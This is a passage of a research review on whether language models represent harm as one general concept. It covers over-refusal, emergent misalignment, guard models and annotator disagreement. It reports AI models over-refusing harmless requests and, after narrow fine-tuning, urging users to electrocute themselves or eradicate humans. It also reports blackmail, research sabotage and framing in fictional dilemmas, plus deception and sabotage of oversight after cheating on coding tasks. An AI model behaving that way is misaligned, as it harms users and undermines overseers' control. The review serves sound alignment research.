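This equals 0.41 when the harm vector a is about 2.2 times as long as the refusal vector b, even though both kinds of refusal contain exactly the same b. The same calculation could also explain why Maskey and colleagues found that removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced harmful refusals more than over-refusals. Removing the direction of a + b removes everything that distinguishes a refused harmful request, but leaves 1 − 0.41², or about 83%, of the refusal component in an over-refused one. The variation between tasks is better evidence for their conclusion, because this simple model does not predict it.

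Training may create the mismatch by teaching models to refuse in the same words whatever the reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by splitting each refusal in a safety training set into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed. They fine-tuned base models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, changing only the answers to the harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then answered three sets of requests.

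| Answers to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest prompts | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, then statement | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

After training on stock statements and reasons, the model refused to explain how to blow up either a house or a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it explained how to blow up the balloon and still warned against blowing up the house. Kim and Kim think that stock statements encourage a model to rely on superficial cues, such as the words "blow up". To give a good reason, a model has to state what is wrong with the particular request, which it cannot do from those words alone.

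In the table, answers to harmless XSTest prompts rose by up to 41 percentage points, while compliance with harmful requests rose by at most four, so the improvement is not simply a result of refusing less. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, but with reasons that named the requested act, it also answered 8% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, up from none. On four harder tests of harmful requests, Llama's average compliance was about the same with reasons only (20%) as with statements and reasons (21%).

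The harmful requests were the same in every version of the training data, so the pattern of over-refusal must depend on how a model learns to refuse as well as which requests it learns to refuse. The compliance figures alone cannot show whether the stock statements changed the model's representation of harm or only the link from harm to refusal. Comparing the harm signal for the balloon question after each kind of training would help answer this.

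## Does training on a few kinds of example change the whole category?

Companies train chat models on a limited set of examples, yet the models also refuse requests that nobody wrote an example for. If a model has one general representation of harm, training on a few kinds of harm should change how it treats the others. If it instead represents harm as an open list of kinds, training should mainly affect the kinds in the examples and those similar to them.

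### Harm directions in OLMo 3 7B

An exploratory report posted on an online forum in 2026 tracks harm directions through the training of OLMo 3 7B. The researchers studied 39 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), from the initial random weights to the finished chat model. They covered seven kinds of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each kind, they computed a difference in means at layer 15 between 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 Alpaca prompts, then tested it on about 150 new requests.

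Even near the random starting point, the directions separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.9. A network with random weights gives different words different activations, which is enough to tell the two collections apart without any concept of harm. When a language model rewrote the test requests in different vocabulary, the early scores for some kinds of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores for violence and privacy stayed high even with random weights, so the rewriting must have left some other cue.

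The researchers also used the harmless rewrites from *False Sense of Security*, such as "How to make a bread". With random weights, the directions separated the harmful originals from these rewrites little better than chance, and the scores rose during training. This is the report's best evidence that the model learns something about harm beyond wording. However, a model that had learned only that "bomb" and "grenade" have similar meanings would also improve on this test.

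The seven directions never merged into one. Their arrangement changed sharply at the start of pretraining and was fairly stable afterwards. The directions for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to a general harm direction computed from all seven kinds, the one for discrimination was further away, and the one for privacy was the clearest outlier. Some of this pattern was present with random weights, so it partly reflects the words in each set.

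The largest change came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, when privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm. This fits the proposal that fine-tuning combined separate harms into the general feature found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But learning a standard refusal could have the same effect. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a similarity of s, and fine-tuning adds the same component of length d to both, at right angles to each. Their similarity becomes

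(s + d²) / (1 + d²)

If d is 0.5, a similarity of 0.2 rises to 0.36, but a similarity of 0.8 rises only to 0.84. A shared refusal signal would therefore increase similarity most for the outliers, even if the model represented the harms themselves as before.

The researchers also used directions from six of the checkpoints to steer the finished chat model. The earliest directions made its answers incoherent or had no reliable effect on refusal. Directions from about 100,000 steps into pretraining onward had modest but predictable effects, and those from after fine-tuning had much larger effects. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a representation that can influence refusal before any safety training.

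### Refusal in base models

Base models other than the Qwen models that Orgad and colleagues studied also refuse some requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a refusal direction computed from the chat model also caused refusals in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

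Both of these models were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may have included chatbot answers. LLaMA 1 7B was trained on older text and still refused about half of the harmful requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and steering it with its own refusal direction often produced replies that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed the mechanism more in this model than in the other two.

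In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that base models refuse because assistants in ordinary text often turn down harmful instructions. Another added that a base model would probably predict much less scrupulous replies from a "henchman". If they are right, whether a base model refuses depends partly on which character's words it is predicting.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training on one narrow kind of bad output can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money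 and advocated eradicating humans.

A general concept of harm would easily explain this, because training that promoted harmful code would also promote other harmful answers. If the model represented harm as an open list, we would expect more bad code, and perhaps more help with hacking, but not advice about electrocution. If the kinds of harm shared a core, the effect should reach most of them but be weaker in some than in others. If the effect depends on wording, it should be strongest on prompts that resemble the training examples in form.

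In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment with wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They tested each model on 44 prompts and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make quick money.

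Rates of misalignment vary widely between experiments. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time but were almost always coherent. In their own experiments that mixed correct and incorrect examples, some misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but only when three-quarters of the code examples were wrong.

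The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it does not depend on a learned habit of refusing. It also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

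### A concept of harm or a character?

The OpenAI researchers looked for this representation by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They measured how much each feature's average activation on the test prompts rose after fine-tuning, then steered the model with 1,000 of the features whose activation had risen most. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other features with strong effects relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

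Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters also do other bad things, so the misbehaviour spreads. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

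If this explanation is right, a model can become broadly misaligned without a general concept of harm. Villains in stories lie, steal and threaten people, so a model could learn that these behaviours go together without representing what makes any of them harmful. Some of the training data that causes emergent misalignment is harmless. In one dataset, the assistant expresses unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, which could suggest an odd or contrary character.

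The toxic persona feature could still represent harmful speech in general, since villains produce a lot of it. Researchers could test this by asking a misaligned model to judge whether requests are harmful. Its judgements should change if fine-tuning changed its concept of harm, but not if fine-tuning changed only the character it plays. In that case the model should still recognise harm, as Llama did after Orgad and colleagues pruned it.

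The misaligned models also differed in ways that a single character doesn't explain. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Steering a model with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase them. No misaligned model's pattern of behaviour matched the effects of any one feature.

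### Format and distance

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets develop much the same internal direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this similarity depends on the format of the training data. They rewrote bad medical advice and the aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, keeping the content the same, and compared the resulting directions.

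| Training sets compared | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.12 |

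Dangerous medical advice and harmless statements of taste produced very similar directions when both were written as conversations. The same medical advice in two formats produced directions that were much less alike. These directions therefore seem to depend more on how the examples are formatted than on whether they are harmful.

Removing directions from OLMo gave further evidence against a single misalignment direction shared across kinds of training data. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found after training on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Format also affected how far misalignment spread. With the same content, training on code produced about half as much misalignment, on average, as training on conversations.

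Li and colleagues could also predict which prompts would be most affected. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the model's activations for the training prompts and measured the distance of 822 other prompts from that average:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

A language model scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. The nearest prompts tended to get the most evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the fine-tuning. The researchers grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and used the layer with the best result for each model, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer.

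*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to different prompts would be afterwards. Both results fit the idea that new behaviour spreads to prompts according to how closely they resemble the training examples, as on an open list. A general concept could also produce this pattern if prompts closer to the training data activated it more strongly.

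Li and colleagues argue that their results rule out a general evil persona. When they told models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers, the models' misbehaviour did not consistently decline with distance from the training data. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does more than switch a model to one evil character for every prompt. It is weaker evidence against a persona feature like the one found in GPT-4o, because that feature could be more active on some prompts than others.

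Superficial properties of the data can also affect how easily training reverses the misalignment. The OpenAI researchers eliminated nearly all of the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports rapid recovery at first, but attributes most of it to differences in answer length. Once the answers were similar in length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

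### How evenly the effect spreads

A single misalignment rate cannot show whether a model has become worse in every respect or only in a few, so Domingues and colleagues tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, toxic language and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment.

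They measured each change as a share of the room left for a behaviour to get worse:

change = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the change ranged from 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen's near-zero result may be due to its unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method left part of its mechanism for moving information between tokens unchanged. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

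The effect also varied by behaviour within each model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the change was 0.446 for deception but 0.080 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Gemma 4 31B's misalignment was almost entirely confined to deception, where the change was 0.425, compared with less than 0.07 for everything else. The models already deceived in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, so Gemma's 0.425 corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

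Deception may spread so readily because several of the datasets consist of wrong answers presented as correct, which train a model to mislead people whatever the subject. Leaving out questions on the same subject as the training data doesn't remove this similarity, so an increase in deception is weaker evidence of a general concept of harm than an increase in, say, discrimination.

Training a model to cheat on programming tasks had a similarly limited effect in one of OpenAI's experiments. The model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model too, so an increase in that feature does not always lead to broad misbehaviour.

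Other experiments change refusal directly. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) trained two chat models to stop refusing one kind of request, then measured how often they refused other kinds. The table shows the percentage of requests that Mistral 7B refused.

| Kind of request | Original model | After training on cybersecurity | After training on safety |
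|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 |

Training on cybersecurity mostly affected cybersecurity and safety, while training on safety affected nearly everything. The wider effect of safety training is not surprising, because "safety" is a broad label and its requests came from several general collections of harmful prompts.

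One general signal could still produce uneven results. Toxic requests might activate the signal so strongly that the model still refuses them after training weakens it. But the model was already refusing only 28% of privacy requests, so many of those it refused were probably close to the point where it would answer. If training on cybersecurity had weakened a signal common to all harms, we would expect refusals of privacy requests to fall too, and they did not. This favours separate parts for different harms, unless the model refuses privacy requests for some other reason.

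Mushtaq and colleagues also compared the internal representations of these kinds of request before training. At an early layer of Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped with all the other kinds. The effects of training roughly followed this pattern, as we would expect if the category were either an open list or a shared core with specific parts. The match could be partly due to chance, because there were only two kinds of training to compare.

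### Training meant to improve behaviour

The effects of training on good behaviour can also spread or stay narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, chose the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

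The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI system behaved well, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger dataset of this kind reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases so close to the test did not improve scores on separate audits of the model's behaviour.

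In another dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and asked an AI system for advice. The system had no harmful action available and only had to help the user think through the situation. Training on this dataset lowered the rate of harmful choices as much as training on cases similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did better than the others on an audit of misaligned behaviour.

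The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Kim and Kim's finding that training on reasons reduces over-refusal is consistent with this explanation.

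A general ability to reason about harm would explain why advice to users affects what Claude does in its own dilemmas. But other Anthropic results suggest that character matters too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to sabotage research when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Sabotage is just as harmful under any name, so the model's good behaviour must have depended partly on which character it was playing.

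These successes seem to be unusual. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with how easily bad behaviour spreads from a few thousand examples of insecure code. However, the effects of good training can spread quickly too. Training on correct health advice almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

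Researchers also judge the two kinds of training by different standards. In work on emergent misalignment, a model that gives malicious answers to 5% of unrelated questions counts as evidence that bad behaviour spreads broadly, while a model that still behaves badly 5% of the time in unfamiliar situations after safety training counts as a failure to generalise. Researchers could test whether bad behaviour spreads more easily than good behaviour by measuring the same behaviours after both kinds of training, in the same model and with similar amounts of data.

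## Can a classifier recognise kinds of harm it was never shown?

Companies often run a second model, called a guard model, to check the requests a chat model receives and the answers it gives. Guard models allow a stricter held-out category test than probes do, because a developer can leave a kind of harm, such as fraud, out of a guard model's safety training entirely. The guard model will still have read about fraud in pretraining, however.

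### Where the boundary of harm is stored

Suppose a company decides to prohibit a new kind of privacy violation: using a private person's public posts to track where they go. A user asks the chat model to read a colleague's posts and list the places the colleague visits each week. Nobody has stolen anything, since the posts are public. The company still wants to let users make the same list from their own posts.

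*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) describes the first of Meta's guard models. The researchers listed six hazards: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Meta's staff labelled 13,997 requests and answers by hand, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to reproduce the labels. Privacy is not on the list, so the model would probably allow the request about the colleague. To add the new prohibition, Meta would need to collect and label examples, then retrain the model.

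The boundary is therefore mostly in the model's weights, but Llama Guard also receives the list of hazards with every conversation. During training, the researchers sometimes deleted an example's hazard from the list and relabelled the example "safe", to teach the model to flag only the listed hazards. A company could try adding a description of the new privacy rule to that list. On a test set labelled under OpenAI's list of hazards, giving Llama Guard OpenAI's categories raised its score from 0.837 to 0.847, where 1 is perfect. Adding two to four examples of each category raised it to 0.872. The categories alone made little difference, either because the model's judgements depended mostly on its weights or because the two lists already agreed on most cases.

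Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from written rules instead of labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls these rules a constitution, though they are separate from the document that describes Claude's values. Some rules describe restricted content and others describe permitted content. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers to fit each rule, which are then translated and paraphrased for variety. The researchers fine-tune a classifier on the results. For the new privacy rule, the company would write one rule against tracking people through their posts and another permitting users to organise their own, then generate examples and retrain. The rules determine the boundary between restricted and permitted content, and training stores that boundary in the classifier's weights.

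OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a third design, a reasoning model that reads a developer's policy each time it classifies something. The company would only have to add a paragraph to its policy. The policy text sets the boundary, although the model's understanding of a phrase such as "private person" still comes from its weights.

The designs also differ in how they handle a request that one policy allows and another forbids. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) notes that content about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children. If a user asks for help inviting someone to dinner, a classifier with one fixed boundary will be wrong for one of the products. A company using constitutional classifiers would train one for each set of rules. With gpt-oss-safeguard,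 it could give the same model two policies. Llama Guard falls in between, because the company could include a dating category in one product's list and omit it from the other's.

Later systems make the policy easier to change. *SingGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of more than 80 types of risk, which a company can narrow, widen or add rules to when it uses the model. *Jev-Guard* (2026) keeps its policies in an editable tree and selects the relevant policy before classifying.

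### False alarms and cost

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers, which used a constitution about chemical weapons, helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuse more than 95% of disguised requests, compared with 14% without them. They also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The training data covered this harm but not these forms of disguise, so the experiment tested whether the classifiers could recognise familiar harm in unfamiliar wording.

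*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that flags less ordinary traffic and uses less compute. A linear probe on the chat model's own activations checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used less than one-fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything.

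Such low rates may not carry over to harm in general, because both systems cover only a narrow range of weapons. The false-positive rate also depends on the rules, and it was about 1.74% when Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a different constitution.

Policy-reading models take longer because they have to reason about each item. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that this is hard to do for all the content on a platform. The company uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own internal version examines. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. Reading a policy can be fast, though. *Jev-Guard* reports an average of 240 milliseconds to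 choose a policy and classify an action.

### Kinds of harm left out of training

The most direct test comes from Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They trained a small guard model, with 86 million weights, on the collection WildGuardMix. They then trained another version without any examples of four randomly chosen kinds of harm. The scores are F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged):

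F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Kind of harm | F1, trained on every kind | F1, trained without these four |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

If each F1 score covers only harmful prompts, every flag is correct, so precision is 1 and recall is F1 / (2 − F1). Recall for copyright requests, the share of them that the model caught, would then have fallen from about 77% to about 45%.

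Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the model learned general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of words specific to each topic. The results for disinformation, fraud and violence fit this conclusion, but they also fit an open list, because similar kinds of harm remained in the training data. One of these, misinformation that causes material harm, is nearly the same as disinformation. Violence resembles toxic language in some ways, and fraud has something in common with cyberattacks, but copyright has no similar category in the training data. The prompts also came from the same collection as the training data, so the test did not involve the change of style that made many probes fail.

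The copyright result is better evidence for a shared core, despite the lower score. The fully trained model flagged 5.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. If the version trained without copyright examples had a similar false alarm rate, catching 45% of copyright requests would be far above chance but well below the fully trained model's score. A score in that range is what we would expect if kinds of harm share a core but also have parts specific to each.

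Nandwana and colleagues tested guard models on Roblox's own list of 25 prohibited categories. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 3.5%, GPT-4o 66.3% and their own Roblox Guard 79.6%. They present this as evidence that Roblox Guard can apply category lists it has not seen. However, they generated much of its training data from a policy document that included all the safety categories, and without that data its F1 was 20.3%. So the experiment is good evidence that examples generated from rules are useful for training, but not that the model recognises unseen harms.

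Roblox's list of prohibited content also includes political figures, spam and directing users to other platforms. A classifier with a perfect general concept of harm should miss many of these, because they aren't especially harmful. A classifier may therefore score low on a company's list only because the company prohibits some things for reasons other than harm.

A model can also recognise that something is harmful without identifying the kind of harm. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B told safe from unsafe inputs with 70% accuracy, but its average F1 for naming the category was 3.86 out of 100. Some of this gap probably comes from differences between the model's list of categories and the test's. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several lists and asked models whether each unsafe prompt belonged to one of the remaining categories.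 Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to assign prompts to a remaining category even when none fit. The category a model names is therefore weak evidence of what it has recognised.

Guard models in everyday use do miss new kinds of harm. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one that the company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records and deployed in March 2026. Over the next three months, it missed gambling promotion, misinformation about physical harm, and misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Sangfor trained later versions to cover them. The researchers chose these cases because the model had missed them, so the cases do not show how often it fails on new harms.

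Retraining can also make a model worse at detecting the harms it was previously trained on. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* proposes training a separate specialist model for each new threat and updating only the router that sends inputs to the specialists. This design makes the list of harms easier to extend, but someone still has to notice each new harm and collect examples of it.

### Policies written after training

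*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on policies that they must read and apply on the spot. It has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies, and a model must identify every rule that the conversation violates. The rules in the first policy are independent. The second policy adds exceptions and conditions. The third expresses the same kinds of rules in entirely invented terms, so that models cannot rely on what they already know about safety.

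One conversation resembles the example of the colleague's posts. A chatbot advises a user on using a named person's public social media content, and the user asks about including location data. That question triggers a rule requiring written consent, which makes an otherwise acceptable answer a violation. The user's deadline triggers a separate exception, which waives one rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve.

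The table shows how often, in percent, models found exactly the right set of violated rules.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
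| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The models are better at judging a single rule than these scores make them look. The first kind of policy has about 16 rules. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 right with probability p¹⁶. A score of 54% then corresponds to a p of about 0.96. The third kind has about 33 rules, and GPT-5.5's score of 12.9% corresponds to a p of about 0.94. That is less impressive given that a model that never reported a violation would judge about 79% of these rules correctly. The scores also leave out cases a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of cases for GPT-5.5.

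When gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Its main difficulty there was combining rules. The same changes raised its score on invented terms only to 8.0%, so policy length does not fully explain the failures. Models seem to apply a privacy rule partly by using what they learned about privacy before seeing the rule.

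The errors on independent rules also give some support to the sceptical view about wording. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without accounting for who had made a claim or whether the speaker was denying it. When the chatbot attributed a view to someone else, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated that view as the chatbot's own.

In OpenAI's internal test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b classified 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy supplied, compared with 43.2% for the larger gpt-5-thinking. Training the model to read policies had raised its score from 32.5%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. The benefits of training on policies may be largely limited to policies similar to those used in training. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one benchmark's training set raised a small guard model's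 score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but made little difference on two others.

A high score on new policies would not show that a model has a general concept of harm, because the same ability would let it enforce a rule against emojis. A good policy reader should ignore harms that its policy leaves out, as Llama Guard's developers intended when they deleted hazards from policies and relabelled the affected examples "safe". Catching an unlisted harm is therefore an error in a test of policy reading, but a success in Islam and Surdeanu's test. Only a test like theirs, which gives the classifier no description of the new harm, directly measures whether it has a general concept of harm.

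### When annotators disagree

All these tests treat somebody's labels as correct, but developers have no standard definition of harm, which is partly why Inan and colleagues wrote their own list of harms. Perspective API, an older tool for moderating online comments, has no category for self-harm, while Roblox's list includes religious content and profanity.

People who apply the same instructions also disagree. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model labelled 1,050 pairs of requests and answers, and all three agreed on 90.29% of them. But one person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103, so they disagreed on at least 58 pairs, or 36% of those the first person marked as harmful. Overall agreement was high mainly because most pairs were plainly safe.

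*Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that annotators who disagreed usually differed by only one step on a four-point scale of harm. This suggests that they broadly share a concept of harm but disagree about where it begins, although a one-step difference in the middle of the scale still changes a request's label from safe to harmful.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three reasons annotators disagree: they may misunderstand the task, the instructions may be ambiguous, or they may have different values. The study covered 350 conversations between people and chatbots, each rated by 123 people. Some raters judged the user's words when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions did not clearly address. In one conversation,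 a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

These kinds of disagreement affect a classifier differently. Suppose annotators mislabel a fraction ε of the examples in each of two equally large classes at random. If μ and ν are the true averages for harmful and harmless examples, the difference in means becomes

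[(1 − ε)μ + εν] − [(1 − ε)ν + εμ] = (1 − 2ε)(μ − ν)

If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, the vector is 70% as long as it would be with correct labels, but it points in the same direction. Random mistakes therefore make a category harder to learn without changing what the classifier learns.

Differences in raters' values can change the category itself, especially when developers settle them by majority vote. Suppose one rater objects to changing the subject and asking follow-up questions, a second to follow-up questions and home remedies, and a third to home remedies and changing the subject. Each practice gets two votes out of three, so the majority labels prohibit all three, although no rater objects to all of them. If each rater instead objected to one different practice, the labels would prohibit none of them.

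A classifier can still learn such a category. Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple models to predict labels from the presence of concepts such as ammunition. On part of the BeaverTails collection, these models matched the original human labels 90% to 91% of the time and the labels from five individual language models 71% to 83% of the time. On WildGuardMix, the original labels were no easier to predict than the language models' labels.

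One type of model they used is a set of rules, and matching any one of them is enough to make a text unsafe, as on an open list. A weighted sum of the same concepts did about as well, so the model's success does not show that annotators think this way.

A classifier can therefore learn a general category from raters who disagree, but in borderline cases it may learn the result of the rule for combining their votes instead of any rater's concept of harm. This limits what held-out tests can show, because if raters disagree about whether a new kind of request is harmful, a classifier that "fails" on it may have given the same answer as the minority of raters.

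### Judgement in the policy's own words

A critic could object that policy-reading models only move this problem into the wording of the policy. The new privacy rule forbids recording where a "private person" goes, but it does not specify whether a local councillor counts as one, or whether a user may check a friend's posts to plan a surprise party. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language", which does not settle whether someone may quote such language to teach about it. The company can add exceptions, but these will also contain words that need interpreting, as Hart's rule about vehicles did.

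The objection is largely right about where the judgement happens. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* makes the user's definitions and thresholds the basis for decisions and stresses that policies need to be well written. *AdaGuard* (2026) tries to keep the model's own views out by having a second model check that the reasoning uses only the scope defined in the policy. That check can catch a model applying a rule that isn't in the policy, but it cannot define "private person" if the policy doesn't. The low scores on invented terms in *SafePyramid* also suggest that policies work as well as they do because models already understand most of the words in them.

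Even so, it matters whether the judgement is in a written policy or only in a classifier's weights. A company can read its policy, find the phrase that caused a bad decision and change it the same day. With only the weights, it has to infer what counts as harmful from the classifier's mistakes. A written policy also makes it easier to tell a disagreement about values from a misunderstanding, because people can argue about a particular sentence.

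Researchers can estimate how much judgement a policy leaves open by measuring how often models disagree when they apply it. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails examples, which came without detailed guidelines. Researchers could give the same models a detailed policy and measure the disagreement again. If it fell sharply, the policy's wording would be enough to decide most cases. Any remaining conflicts would show which phrases are still open to interpretation.
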